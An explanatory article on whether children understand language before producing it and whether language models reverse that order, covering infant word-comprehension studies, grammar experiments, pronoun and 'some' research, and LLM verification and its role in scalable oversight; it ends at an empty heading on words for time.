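# Understanding before speaking in people, and whether language models reverse the order

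## What is being claimed about people and about models?

Children usually understand words for some time before they say them. Several researchers have described the reverse in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They say these models write fluently but have a weaker grasp of what they write.

A toddler who fetches the ball when asked "Where's the ball?" may have nothing to say when a parent puts it in a box and asks what is inside. Dapretto and Bjork (2000), in *The Development of Word Retrieval Abilities in the Second Year*, tested this by hiding familiar objects in boxes for children between 14 and 24 months old. The children with the smallest speaking vocabularies could usually find an object when they heard its name, but they seldom named it when an experimenter asked what was in the box, even though their parents had reported that they already used the word.

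*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The researchers prompted it for a two-paragraph story about three people building a house. In GPT-4's story, the three spend years "saving money and sketching designs" before one of them, Bob, draws a two-storey country house. Asked how many designs the characters sketched, GPT-4 replied that the story mentions only one. The expected answer was "many". GPT-4 probably made this mistake because the story gives Bob's design much more attention than the earlier ones. Still, few people would expect the mistake from someone answering questions about their own story, though West and colleagues assumed that human authors would avoid it and did not test this.

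Researchers use "understand" for several different abilities, so whether GPT-4 reverses the order seen in toddlers depends on what the word means in each case.

### What the terms mean

*Comprehension* is getting from a word or sentence to its meaning, and *production* is getting from a meaning to a word or sentence that expresses it. In *Asymmetries in Language Use Reveal Asymmetries in the Grammar*, the linguists Hendriks, de Hoop and Lamers treat the two as one grammar running in opposite directions. A listener starts with a form and looks for the best meaning, while a speaker starts with a meaning and looks for the best form.

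Understanding a word and saying it make different demands on memory. Dapretto and Bjork, following the psychologist Janellen Huttenlocher, point out that a listener has to recognise a word's sounds and recall what it stands for. A speaker has to recall the sounds with no outside cue, then hold them in memory while planning and making the movements of speech. Adults experience this difference when a word is on the tip of the tongue. They cannot find it, but would recognise it at once if somebody else said it.

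*Judgment* is saying whether a sentence, an answer or a piece of work is right, acceptable or good. It usually needs comprehension and something more. A listener has to understand "The capital of France is London" and know some geography to reject it. A small child can understand "him hitted me" without any view on whether it is good English. So a wrong judgment, or no judgment at all, does not show that comprehension failed.

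Researchers who study models mostly use different terms, partly because it is disputed whether a model starts from a meaning that it then expresses. *Generation* is when a model writes text in reply to a prompt. A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The model answers a multiple-choice or yes/no question the same way, except that only a few short replies count as answers.

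*Discrimination* is choosing the right answer from a set of candidates, where the wrong options are called *foils*. *Verification* is accepting a correct candidate answer and rejecting an incorrect one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) give the example that "What is the capital of France?" tests generation, while "Is Paris the capital of France?" tests verification. They compare generation and verification to recall and recognition in people, such as remembering a name versus picking it from a list.

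Verification can go wrong in two directions, since a model may reject Paris or accept London. A model that accepted everything would look excellent on a test made up only of correct candidates. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues score verification, averaged over many facts, as

(1 − α) × P(accept | correct candidate) + α × P(reject | wrong candidate) − max(α, 1 − α)

where α is the share of candidates that are wrong. The last term subtracts what a model would score by always giving the commoner verdict. If one candidate in ten is wrong, a model has to get above 0.9 before its verification counts for anything. The choice of foil matters as well, as Davidson and colleagues note: a model will turn down "Banana" as the capital of France far more readily than it turns down "London".

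Studies use "understand" for different abilities. The children in Dapretto and Bjork's study showed comprehension. West and colleagues tested understanding in models partly by discrimination and partly by asking a model questions about its own text, which they compare to an oral examination. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, had models grade answers to trivia questions, which is verification, and counted this as understanding. A claim such as "models generate better than they understand" could rest on any of these tests, and a model that does badly on one need not do badly on the others.

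### Four meanings of "first"

The word "first" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that understanding comes *earlier in time*, as when a child understands "ball" in March and says it in June. It can mean that understanding *scores higher* at one moment, whatever the history. Clark, in *First Language Vocabulary Acquisition*, describes this kind of lead as lifelong, because adults still understand more varieties of their language than they can speak. Some people mean that understanding is *necessary*, so that nobody produces a sentence, an essay or a proof without it. And some mean that understanding is *predictive*, item by item, so that knowing which words a child understands helps a researcher guess which words the child says.

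An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Anna is learning ten Dutch words. A tester checks her comprehension by saying a word and having her point to one of four pictures, and checks her production by showing her a picture and having her name it. After a week she points correctly for four words and names none, so her comprehension came first. After two months she gets seven words right on each test, so her comprehension score is no longer higher. Three of the words she can name are ones she learned from print and doesn't recognize when a Dutch speaker says them, so passing the comprehension test was not necessary for passing the production test. She names all three of the words she doesn't recognize by ear but only four of the seven she does, so if anything she is less likely to be able to name a word she understands.

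Ben takes the same tests, understands all ten words and names five. He scores higher on comprehension, and his results are consistent with comprehension being necessary for production. But his comprehension results cannot predict which five words he will name, because they are the same for all ten. Carla spoke Dutch fluently as a girl and has lived abroad since. She still understands every word but can no longer produce most of them. Her comprehension score is higher because her production declined, so the gap does not show which ability she acquired first.

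The strongest of the four claims is that understanding a word is necessary for naming it. If Anna named only words she understood, her comprehension score could never be lower than her naming score, and no word could enter her speech before she understood it. But she could also understand words earlier and score higher on comprehension even if naming did not require understanding.

If a person or a model produces more items than it understands, on two tests that cover the same items and are equally strict, then it must be producing some items that it does not understand. That would be strong evidence of a reversed order, but it is hard to make the two tests equally strict. Anna has a one-in-four chance of pointing to the right picture by luck, but almost no chance of producing the right Dutch word that way.

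The abstract of the paper by West and colleagues makes claims in all four senses, and each claim needs its own evidence. It says that in people basic understanding almost always "precedes" the ability to generate expert-level work, which is a claim about time. It says that models' generative abilities are "not contingent upon" understanding, a claim about necessity, and "can therefore exceed" it, a claim about score. It also reports a "weaker correlation" between the two abilities in models than in people, a claim about prediction, although the correlation is across whole tasks (summarising, holding a conversation) and not across single items.

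### The argument in four steps

The argument that runs from toddlers to the reliability of AI systems goes like this:

1. In people, understanding comes first, and speaking or writing follows.
2. In language models it does not. They can generate text of a quality that their understanding does not match.
3. Models' cognition is therefore alien: it differs from ours in how it is built, and not merely in how much of it there is.
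4. Their judgments therefore deserve less trust than those of a person who writes equally well.

West and colleagues give the first three steps in milder words. They describe a divergence in the "configuration" of intelligence and recommend studying models as a "counterpoint to human intelligence, rather than a parallel". The word "alien" is stronger than their wording. Oh and colleagues applied the idea to models as graders, which step 4 covers.

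Step 1 conflates two claims about people. The familiar one is about children, who understand words and structures months or even years before they use them, according to Macmillan's *Language Development*, a textbook chapter. The part of West and colleagues' hypothesis that concerns people, however, is about experts, and they cite research on expertise for it. Neither claim establishes the other. Showing that a two-year-old understands "ball" before saying it does not show that a lawyer must understand contract law before drafting a passable contract. The claim about children also has exceptions. Hendriks and colleagues discuss an experiment in which young children put subject and object in the right order when speaking more reliably than they used that order to interpret sentences they heard.

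Researchers disagree about step 2. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Language production is harder than comprehension for children and language models*, report that models show the same asymmetry as children, and Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to verify new facts before they could generate them. These results can be consistent with the formal hypothesis of West and colleagues, which is that a model should understand less than a person who generates equally well. Such a model could still score higher on understanding than on generation. Whether that would count as a reversed order depends partly on which sense of "first" is meant.

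Step 3 requires a link between the order in which abilities appear and the way a mind is built. West and colleagues suggest some possible links, including that training rewards a model directly for reproducing text and rewards understanding only where it helps with that. Hu and colleagues instead propose that the order comes from a difference between the tasks. A speaker has to select one exact word, whereas a listener usually has to choose a response within a fairly narrow context. If that difference explains why comprehension comes first, any learner facing the two tasks would tend to show the same order, and the order would be better evidence about the tasks than about the learner.

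There are two arguments for step 4, and only the first relies on step 3. Oh and colleagues observe that people presume a human grader understands the task and could carry it out, and that anyone who uses a model as a grader often presumes the same of the model. If a model's abilities don't go together as they do in people, that presumption no longer holds. The second argument is that if a model judges worse than it writes, its good writing is poor evidence of good judging, whether or not the model is unlike people.

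Oh and colleagues found two kinds of mismatch. GPT-4 sometimes answered a trivia question correctly and then marked the same answer wrong. It also sometimes answered a question wrongly and then marked another model's correct answer as correct. Oh and colleagues treat the second kind as a defect and call it "unfaithful", because the mark cannot rest on GPT-4's own answer. Davidson and colleagues would expect it, because a model that is better at verifying answers than at generating them can recognise an answer it could not have produced.

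### Scalable oversight

Step 4 matters most to people who want to use models to supervise other models. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI work that people cannot easily check unaided. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the problem to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term for the supervision of systems more intelligent than humans. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also include cases where human supervision is merely scarce or limited. The wider definition fits current practice better, because an AI agent can be hard to supervise without being more intelligent than its reviewer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or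 work outside the reviewer's field.

Developers need supervision during training as well as after it. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and developers then adjust the model towards the highly rated ones. Developers don't need raters when a program can check the answers, as it often can for code. Elasky and colleagues explain that for creative writing and the design of experiments, which have no such check, developers rely on labels from human experts, ratings from models, or both. Human labels are expensive. People also usually provide them in advance, so the labels may apply to the kind of answers an earlier version of the model gave. Using a model as an *evaluator* to grade or compare outputs is cheaper, and the model is available at any time.

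Most proposals for scalable oversight give some of the judging to models, though the amount varies. In debate, one model argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides between them. The judge was originally meant to be human, but Elasky and colleagues used a weaker model. In recursive reward modelling, developers build a hierarchy of models that score other models' work, with human judgment at the top. In constitutional AI, people write principles and a model gives feedback by applying them.

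All of these depend on verification in the sense defined above, and its two kinds of error are not equally harmful. An evaluator that rejects a correct answer withholds a reward the model should have received, while one that accepts a wrong answer, as Elasky and colleagues point out, trains the model to treat flawed reasoning as acceptable.

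## Do children understand language before they produce it?

Children understand words before they produce them. Months before they speak, infants link some common nouns with the things those nouns name, and one-year-olds understand several times as many words as they say. The evidence for grammar is weaker, because children in the best-known experiment could guess correctly more easily when listening than when speaking. The size of the gap between understanding and speaking also depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

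Comprehension is harder to measure than production. Researchers can record a child's speech and count the words, but they have to infer understanding from other behavior, such as looking, pointing or fetching, and infants soon lose interest. In *Comprehension and Production in Early Language Development*, Bates (1993) discussed a study of language in chimpanzees and agreed with its researchers that work on children had neglected comprehension in favor of production.

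### Understanding words in the first year

*At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns* (Bergelson and Swingley, 2012) reports an experiment on 33 infants aged 6 to 9 months. The results challenged psychologists' long-held belief that infants spend most of their first year learning the sounds of their language and start to understand words between 9 and 15 months.

Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen while a camera tracked the infant's gaze. On 32 trials the screen showed two photographs, one of a food-related item and one of a body part, such as a banana and some hair. The parent heard a sentence over headphones, such as "Where's the banana?", and repeated it aloud. The parent wore a visor to avoid seeing the screen and giving the answer away. On another 16 trials the screen showed a single scene, such as a face or a table with four items on it,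 and the parent named one thing in it. The infants had no training beforehand, so whatever they knew about the words came from ordinary life at home.

Infants like looking at some pictures more than others, whatever anyone is saying. Bergelson and Swingley removed this preference by comparing how long an infant looked at the same picture under two different sentences:

score = (share of looking at the banana when the parent says "banana") − (share of looking at the banana when the parent says "hair")

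An infant who knows neither word should score about zero, even if that infant prefers one of the pictures. The average score was 0.074, meaning infants spent about 7 percentage points more of their looking time on a picture when the parent named it. Of the 33 infants, 26 scored above zero, which would happen about once in a thousand times if they were looking at random. The 6- and 7-month-olds also scored above zero when considered separately, so the result was not due only to the older infants.

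Seven points is a small shift, and it is an average over many words and infants. Bergelson and Swingley acknowledge that their design cannot show which words any one infant knew, or how many. It is also unclear how much of each word's meaning the infants knew. When the choice is between a banana and some hair, an infant can succeed by knowing only that "banana" has something to do with meals. The scene trials are stricter, because there the banana sits beside juice and milk. On those trials 22 of the 33 infants scored above zero, but the average was only about 4 points, and the word-by-word analysis fell just short of statistical significance. So there is better evidence that 6-month-olds connect "banana" with roughly the right kind of thing than that they can tell a banana from the juice next to it.

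The infants' parents were largely unaware of this knowledge. Thirty of them filled in a checklist of 395 words, and the most common answer was that the infant understood none of them. No parent reported that the infant said any of the words in the experiment. If the looking scores reflect understanding, the infants understood these words before they said them.

Later results are mixed. Bergelson and Swingley (2015), in *Early word comprehension in infants*, repeated the finding in 49 infants aged 6 to 16 months, using new words and video clips instead of photographs. *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?* reports no sign of word knowledge at that age unless the infants also had cues from frequency. Words that do not name objects seem to come later, since infants aged 10 to 13 months did better than chance on them and those aged 6 to 9 months did not. Other early signs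 are limited to particular words. Infants pick out the sound of their own name at about four and a half months, and at six months they look more at a video of their mother than one of their father when they hear "mummy".

The evidence that children understand words before they say them is therefore stronger than the evidence that they start understanding them at six months. If infants first understood nouns at 9 or 10 months instead, the gap between understanding and speaking would shrink to two or three months, because most children say their first words around their first birthday.

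Understanding also speeds up before speech does. In the 2012 experiment, scores barely changed between 6 and 13 months, then rose sharply at around 14 months. Only 20 of the children were 14 months or older, so that study alone is weak evidence of a jump, but the 2015 replication found one at the same age. Bergelson and Swingley suggest that by then children understand whole sentences better and may have worked out that the experiment is a game of finding things. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why do some kids learn to talk earlier than others?* (2024), Bergelson says comprehension improves near the first birthday and the burst in spoken words comes at around 18 months.

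### Words understood and words said

A 1979 study by the psychologist Helen Benedict followed eight children. They understood fifty words at about 13 months and could say fifty about five months later.

Most of the larger samples come from parents, usually through a checklist called the MacArthur–Bates Communicative Development Inventory, on which they mark the words their child understands and the words their child says. Researchers have adapted it to many languages, and an open database called Wordbank pools the results. On these lists, comprehension can be far ahead of production. In *Early acquisition of complex syntax in Mandarin-speaking infants*, the parents of twelve infants aged 13 to 16 months reported that their children understood 42 words on average and said 9. The totals ranged from 2 to 88 words understood and from 1 to 22 said.

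Parents answer the checklist consistently. C-Path's *COA At-a-Glance*, a summary of the checklist's properties by a non-profit institute that works on drug development, reports correlations between a first and a second completion of 0.87 for comprehension and 0.95 for production. But parents can be consistently wrong. A mother who says "Get your shoes" while pointing at them may credit her son with understanding "shoes" when he is following her finger, and she may well do so again a month later. Parents of very young infants probably underestimate comprehension, if Bergelson and Swingley are right about what those infants know.

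The checklists have a less obvious limitation that matters more for the question of order. The Sherlock Center, a disability centre at Rhode Island College, tells parents in its *Instructions for Completing the Language Inventory* to mark a word as spoken only if the child also understands it. *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross‐Syndrome Evidence* (D'Souza, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) counted spoken words the same way in a British version of the checklist. Under this rule, a child can never score higher on production than on comprehension. The checklists can still show how large the gap is, and 42 words against 9 is a real finding because the two numbers could have been almost equal. But they cannot show that production never runs ahead of comprehension, because the scoring makes that result impossible to record.

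Testing children directly, as Dapretto and Bjork did with their hidden objects, avoids this problem. Kunene-Nicolas and Ahmed tested 36 children aged 25 to 36 months who were learning isiZulu, a language of South Africa, using a picture-naming game they adapted from Italian researchers. The *Editorial to the South African Journal of Communication Disorders special issue* in which their work appeared reports that comprehension was ahead of production in these children too.

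The mix of words children say also differs from the mix they understand. In *Production Is Only Half the Story*, Alcock (2017) interviewed the parents of 208 infants aged 8 to 20 months who were hearing one of two East African languages. Verbs made up less than 10% of the first words the infants said but 15% of the first words they understood. Nouns seem to pass from understanding into speech more readily than verbs do, so a record of early speech alone misrepresents what a child knows.

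*Basic language comprehension and production in >100,000 young children* (Bornstein and Hendricks, 2011) has by far the largest sample, drawn from a UNICEF household survey of 101,250 children aged 2 to 9 in sixteen developing countries. Comprehension was slightly ahead of production overall, and both levelled off at age five. Children who did well on one tended to do well on the other, though the correlation was only small to medium. It was somewhat stronger among the 38,845 children under five.

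The survey's gap is slight compared with 42 against 9 because the survey measured something much cruder than vocabulary. Caregivers answered short yes/no questions. One question on speech from the UNICEF series, listed in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), asks whether the child speaks at all, and a child who can say "any recognizable words" counts as a yes. A three-year-old with ten words and a three-year-old with a thousand therefore get the same answer. Most children pass, which leaves little room for a gap. The survey is useful mainly because it shows understanding ahead of speech outside the wealthy countries where most research on child language takes place.

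### "Fis" and "fish"

Jean Berko and Roger Brown reported in 1960 that a child called his inflatable plastic fish a "fis". When an adult asked, "Is this your fis?", he said no. When the adult asked, "Is this your fish?", he answered, "Yes, my fis." The usual interpretation is that he could hear the difference between "s" and "sh" and knew which one belonged in the word, but could not yet say "sh".

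This is evidence about hearing and pronouncing sounds. It has little to do with meaning, since the boy already knew what a fish was. It may also understate how well he could pronounce the word. Some children pronounce two sounds with a slight difference that instruments can detect but adults can't hear. If the boy was one of them, the "fis" he said and the "fis" he rejected were different words to him.

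Mispronunciation does not explain the gap between the words children understand and the words they say either. The Sherlock Center tells parents to count childish versions of a word, so "pasketti" counts as "spaghetti" and "fis" would count as "fish". On average, the Mandarin-learning infants understood 33 more words than they said in any recognisable form.

### Grammar and the 1963 experiment

In 1963, Colin Fraser, Ursula Bellugi and Roger Brown published the classic test of whether three-year-olds understand a grammatical contrast before they can use it. One of their ten contrasts was between "The sheep is jumping" and "The sheep are jumping". The noun is the same in both, so a listener can tell whether there is one sheep or more than one only from "is" or "are". Each sentence had a matching picture.

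The experimenter tested each grammatical contrast with a pair of sentences and three tasks. In the comprehension task, the experimenter said both sentences, then repeated one, and the child pointed to the matching picture. In the production task, the experimenter said both sentences without showing which picture each belonged to, then pointed to a picture and asked the child for its sentence. In the imitation task, there were no pictures and the child repeated what the experimenter said. Children did best at imitation, next best at comprehension and worst at production. Other researchers took the gap between comprehension and production as experimental proof that children understand grammar before they use it.

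Two papers in 1972 undermined that conclusion. Fernald's *Control of grammar in imitation, comprehension, and production* reanalysed the 1963 experiment and found that its scoring had introduced an artifact. Baird criticised the experiment over the role of chance in its results. A child who is pointing has only two possible answers, one of them right, while a child who is speaking can fail by saying "sheep jump", "they're playing" or nothing. Two children with the same knowledge of "is" and "are" would therefore get different scores if one pointed and the other spoke.

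Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a child knows a share k of the contrasts and guesses on the rest, with a probability g of guessing right. The expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) × g

Suppose a child knows 40% of the contrasts (the numbers are invented). In the pointing task g is 0.5, so the child scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. If the child almost never says the right sentence by luck, g for production is close to zero and the production score is about 40%. Comprehension then appears to lead by 30 points, although the child knows the same amount in both tasks. The true value of g for production was probably somewhat above zero, because the child had just heard both sentences and could repeat one at random. That would reduce the spurious lead but not remove it.

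Correcting for guesses removes one reason to believe that comprehension comes first, but it does not show that children understand and use grammar equally well. There are other reasons to expect a difference. Children who are starting to combine words usually leave out "the", "is" and most endings, even when repeating a sentence an adult has just said, so the absence of a word from a child's speech is poor evidence that the child has not noticed it. Listening studies also find that infants pick up abstract patterns, while toddlers' own speech mostly sticks to particular words and phrases, though some of that difference comes from the methods, as it did in 1963. The safest conclusion is that comprehension probably leads for some structures, though the 1963 scores can't be used to measure by how much, and that production can be ahead for others, such as the word order discussed by Hendriks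 and colleagues.

### Why would understanding come first?

The simplest explanation, that speaking is physically difficult, must account for some of the early gap but not all of it. A child has to coordinate breath, tongue and lips, and "sh" takes practice. If that were the whole explanation, the gap should close once children can pronounce their language, and it does not. D'Souza and colleagues cite 2013 research by Gershkoff-Stowe and Hahn in which typical adults still understood words more easily than they produced them.

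Speaking demands more of memory than understanding does, which would explain why the gap lasts into adulthood. It is still unclear why going from sound to meaning should be easier than going from meaning to sound, when both connect the same two things.

D'Souza and colleagues propose that the gap between understanding and producing words may come from the words and objects themselves. A child who hears "dog" can understand it by thinking of any dog, but a child who sees a golden retriever has to choose one word when "puppy", "pet", "doggy" and "animal" are all available. Dogs also look very different from one another, in life, in picture books and as plush toys, whereas the word "dog" sounds much the same each time. To test whether these differences could produce a gap by themselves, they built a small neural network that is far simpler than a language model, has no grammar and does not have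 to articulate words.

The network consists of two square grids of 144 units each, one for sounds and one for sights. Each sound or sight is a list of ten numbers, and each unit also stores a list of ten numbers, random at first. When an input arrives, the network finds the unit whose list is most similar to it, then adjusts the lists of that unit and its neighbours to resemble the input a little more. After many inputs, similar ones activate units that are close together, so a patch of the sight grid comes to stand for dogs. Every unit in one grid is also linked to every unit in the other, and when a sound and a sight arrive together, the links between the units they activate grow stronger.

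D'Souza and colleagues trained this network on twenty invented words. Each word had eight pronunciations and eight visual examples, all random variations on a prototype. The visual examples varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.25 against 0.05 for the pronunciations. After each of 400 rounds of training, they tested comprehension by presenting a sound and checking whether the right object became active in the sight grid, and production by presenting a sight and checking for the right label in the sound grid.

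Comprehension was consistently ahead of production. The eight pronunciations of a word are so alike that they activate few different units, so the links from those units are trained often. The eight sights activate more units, so each is trained less often to activate the label. D'Souza and colleagues measured this spread as the share of a grid's units that won for at least one example, which was 0.68 in the sight grid and 0.28 in the sound grid.

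The simulation shows that comprehension can run ahead of production without any difficulty of articulation. It is weaker evidence for why this happens in children. D'Souza and colleagues chose the two amounts of variation because they reliably gave comprehension the advantage, so that advantage can't count as a successful prediction. The network also learned only simple pairs of words and objects, so the results don't cover verbs or grammar. A more independent test would look for effects that weren't built into the model. For instance, if visual variety drives the gap, the gap should be smaller for words such as "moon", whose referents look much alike. Checklist data could test this.

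### Children with Williams syndrome

D'Souza and colleagues tested one such consequence. If the gap between understanding and speaking depends on how learners group what they see, children who see and group things differently should have a different gap. Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition in which people are often unusually sociable but have particular difficulty with visual and spatial tasks. Parents had told earlier researchers that their children with the syndrome "could say many words they did not understand".

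Earlier studies gave mixed results, and most had fewer than 14 participants. The largest, by Mervis and Pitts, tested 76 children aged 4 to 15 with the syndrome and found that, relative to the norms for their age, they did better at comprehension than at production, the opposite of what the parents described.

D'Souza and colleagues collected checklists of 418 words for 67 British children with Williams syndrome, aged 7 months to 6 years, and compared them with 1,210 typically developing children from Wordbank, aged 12 to 25 months. Because children with the syndrome learn words late, matching by age would have been misleading, so the researchers worked out how many words a typical child says for any given number of words understood. Of the 67 children with Williams syndrome, 47 said more words than that, but only 9 of 27 children with Down syndrome did, and 4 of 15 with fragile X syndrome,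 another genetic condition that affects learning.

A child with Williams syndrome who understands a hundred words is usually older than a typical child who understands that many, and might say more words for that reason alone. The children with fragile X syndrome are some evidence against this explanation, because they were about as old as the children with Williams syndrome and most of them said fewer words than expected. But there were only 15 of them, and fragile X often delays speech in particular.

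These results show a smaller gap in Williams syndrome, but they could not have shown a reversed one, because the checklist counted a spoken word only if the parent believed the child understood it. They therefore do not test the parents' original claim that their children say words they do not understand.

D'Souza and colleagues impaired their network in seventeen ways to find out what might shrink the gap between understanding and production. They made the grids smaller, added noise to the inputs, or weakened the effect of a winning unit on its neighbours, and applied these changes to sounds, sights or both. Smaller grids and noisier inputs slowed learning without reducing the gap. Weakening the neighbour effect for sights reduced the gap greatly, mostly by improving production, while the same change for sounds had much less effect.

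Only one of the seventeen versions matched the children in both learning words late and having a significantly smaller gap between comprehension and production. It combined smaller grids and noisier inputs throughout with a weakened neighbour effect for sights. On a measure that adds up the words learned over the whole of training, its gap was about half that of the original network, 549 against 1,128, because comprehension fell by 770 and production by 191. Every unit in the sight grid won for at least one visual example, and the units that won for the same word were scattered across the grid. D'Souza and colleagues conclude that the network was learning to name each dog separately, without forming a general category of dogs that the word could activate.

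The fit is less impressive because it was found by searching through seventeen versions, and the statistical support for the reduced gap was moderate (62 of 100 sampled points lay above the typical line, compared with 50 expected by chance). The contrast between impairing sights and impairing sounds is better evidence because it does not depend on picking the best-fitting version. It supports the view that the gap reflects how a learner sorts what it sees and hears, and it fits with research on bilingual children, which finds that the size of the gap varies with the language they are exposed to.

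D'Souza and colleagues conclude that testing children with Williams syndrome only by asking them to name things may miss gaps in understanding, because some of these children may use words they do not fully understand.

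## When do people produce language that they do not fully understand?

Young children sometimes correctly use words that they misunderstand when someone else says them. The best evidence concerns pronouns, the order of subject and object, and the word "some". The tests themselves cause some of these failures, but probably not all. Speaking correctly before understanding doesn't mean that a child has separate grammars for speaking and listening. Linguists have shown that a single set of grammatical rules can put understanding ahead of speech in some parts of language and behind it in others.

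### Pronouns

In a 1990 experiment, the linguists Yu-Chin Chien and Kenneth Wexler showed children a picture of Mama Bear touching herself while Goldilocks stood nearby, and asked, "Is Mama Bear touching her?" Adults say no, because "her" has to mean somebody else. Five-year-olds said yes about half the time, although children of that age have little trouble with "herself".

Hendriks, Siekman and colleagues (2007), in *Pronouns in competition*, report that children misinterpret pronouns until they are six or seven, and that their answers look like guesses. According to *A closer look at pronoun comprehension*, studies in several languages have also found that children perform at chance on pronouns but interpret reflexives (words such as "herself") with high accuracy. Yet by the age of four, children use both appropriately in their own speech.

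Four-year-olds are good at choosing between "her" and "herself" within a sentence, but less good at checking that a listener will know who a pronoun refers to. In *Referential choice across the lifespan*, Hendriks, Koster and Hoeks set out to explain why children and elderly adults produce ambiguous pronouns, as when someone telling a story about two girls says "she" without making clear which girl.

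The psycholinguist Anastasia Conroy and her colleagues argued in 2009 that the tests cause much of the difficulty. When a question is about Mama Bear and she is in the middle of the picture, a child may take "her" to mean Mama Bear because nobody else seems relevant. When Conroy's team told four-year-olds stories in which another character was an obvious candidate, the children mostly rejected the wrong reading. Chien and Wexler's results also suggest that children know more than the Mama Bear question reveals. When five-year-olds saw several bears touching themselves and were asked "Is every bear touching her?", they correctly said no about 84% of the time.

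Earlier explanations blamed the mistake on children's limited knowledge of how people use language in conversation, or on their limited mental resources. In 2007, Hendriks and her co-authors objected that children make the mistake only in some languages and some kinds of sentence, whereas a general weakness of either sort should affect children everywhere. This is a good argument if researchers tested the languages in the same way. If they told children better stories in one language than in another, the difference could come from the stories.

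### Who is pushing whom

In *The car is pushing the cow*, only word order shows which one is pushing. Dutch works the same way in simple sentences like this. Cannizzaro and Hendriks (2020), in *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions in Dutch*, tested how well 32 Dutch children understood and produced such sentences. To test comprehension, they played a sentence and had the child point to one of two animated pictures, which showed the same action with the roles swapped. To test production, they showed the child one picture and had the child describe it to a hand puppet whose eyes were closed.

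| | Chose the right picture | Put subject and object in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year-olds | 54% | 81% |
| Three-year-olds | 70% | 92% |
| Adults | 97% | 100% |

The two-year-olds' production score comes from only five children, because the other ten gave too few usable answers. The three-year-olds' score is better evidence, since 16 of the 17 stayed in the analysis.

Guessing made comprehension look better than production in the 1963 experiment on "is" and "are", but it can't explain why production would look better than comprehension. Guessing should also affect both Dutch tasks, because Cannizzaro and Hendriks counted only whether a child put subject and object in the right order or the reverse. If children who did not know the rule were right half the time by luck in each task, the three-year-olds knew it for 40% of the sentences they heard and 84% of those they said.

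Children's correct word order in speech may not be luck, though. Eye tracking showed that both children and adults looked at the one doing the action before the one it was done to. Cannizzaro and Hendriks take this as a sign that children plan sentences as adults do. But children may instead name whatever catches their eye first, which would usually produce the right order even if they didn't know that order carries meaning.

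Critics objected that earlier experiments, in which children acted out sentences with toys, were too demanding, so Cannizzaro and Hendriks added a test in which children only had to watch the two pictures while the sentence played. The children's share of looking at the right picture never rose above 60%, compared with almost 80% for adults. The comparison is imperfect, because the adults were choosing a picture and the three-year-olds may have been bored. A bigger problem is that three-year-olds in an earlier Dutch experiment with toys understood 92% of the sentences about animals and vehicles. With pictures, which are supposed to be easier, three-year-olds scored only 70% on the same sentences. So production is fairly consistently ahead of understanding at age two, including in the toy experiments, but the size of the gap at age three depends heavily on the test.

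Three-year-olds understood 79% of sentences in which an animal acted on a vehicle but only 54% of those in which a vehicle acted on an animal. Robin Chapman and Jon Miller had found something similar in English, where children between 20 and 32 months old were right about half the time on sentences such as "The boat is pulling the girl". Many of them had the girl pull the boat. The same children put the words in the right order more than 80% of the time when they described such scenes themselves.

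Children notice word order well before this. Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff asked 17-month-olds "Where is Cookie Monster washing Big Bird?" while showing them two videos, one of that scene and one with the roles reversed. Both characters were animate, so only the order of the names indicated which video matched, and the children looked longer at the matching one. So understanding, at least in this weak form, comes before production. Later, children score higher on production than on comprehension when the comprehension test uses sentences whose word order conflicts with their expectation that living things do the acting.

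### "Some" and "all"

Adults who hear "Some of the roses are red" usually infer that some are not. The sentence would still be true if every rose were red, but listeners reason that a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists call this inference a *scalar implicature*.

Children are slow to learn to infer "not all" from "some", though how slow depends on the experiment. Mognon, Sprenger and colleagues (2021) review the results in *Complex Inferential Processes Are Needed for Implicature Comprehension, but Not for Implicature Production*. In one study, participants judged sentences such as "Some giraffes have long necks" with no picture or story. Adults rejected them 59% of the time and 11-year-olds 15%. In another, the sentence "Some Smurfs are going on a boat" came with a picture of all five Smurfs on the boat, and six-year-olds rejected it almost as often as adults (83% against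 87%). When children could show their interpretation through an action instead of a judgment, 73% of five-year-olds treated "some" as "not all".

Children use "some" properly much earlier. Italian children aged about three and a half to five and a half described stories in which all or only part of a group of characters did something, and they never used "some" for the whole group. In another study, researchers examined 2,883 sentences containing "some" that five English children had said between the ages of two and five. In about 19% of them, the child plausibly meant "not all", as in "The puzzle is missing some pieces". All five children had used "some" this way by about the age of three. Their mothers did so only 16% of the time, so the children's low figure is normal. But the researchers inferred the meanings from a few lines of conversation, which is less reliable than a test.

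The psychologists Napoleon Katsos and Nafsika Smith tested both understanding and production in the same children. When a character, Mr Caveman, said that some of the carrots had been picked up although all of them had, most of the children accepted this. When the children described such scenes, they said "all", gave a number or said "the carrots". Katsos and his colleagues concluded that children notice when a sentence gives too little information but let it pass because it is true. A different study gives this view some support. Five-year-olds who had accepted such sentences then heard an "all" sentence and a "some" sentence and had to pick the better description. They chose correctly 95% of the time.

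Mognon and colleagues doubt that children are so tolerant. They note that 18-month-olds correct an adult who misunderstands a request, even when the adult hands over the right toy. That is weak evidence, since a toddler can care about being understood without caring whether "some" was the best word. Their other argument is stronger, though it rests on little data. Eye tracking suggests that five-year-olds take longer than adults to work out that "some" means "not all", which would be surprising if they understood the word as adults do and were just being lenient.

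### Words for time

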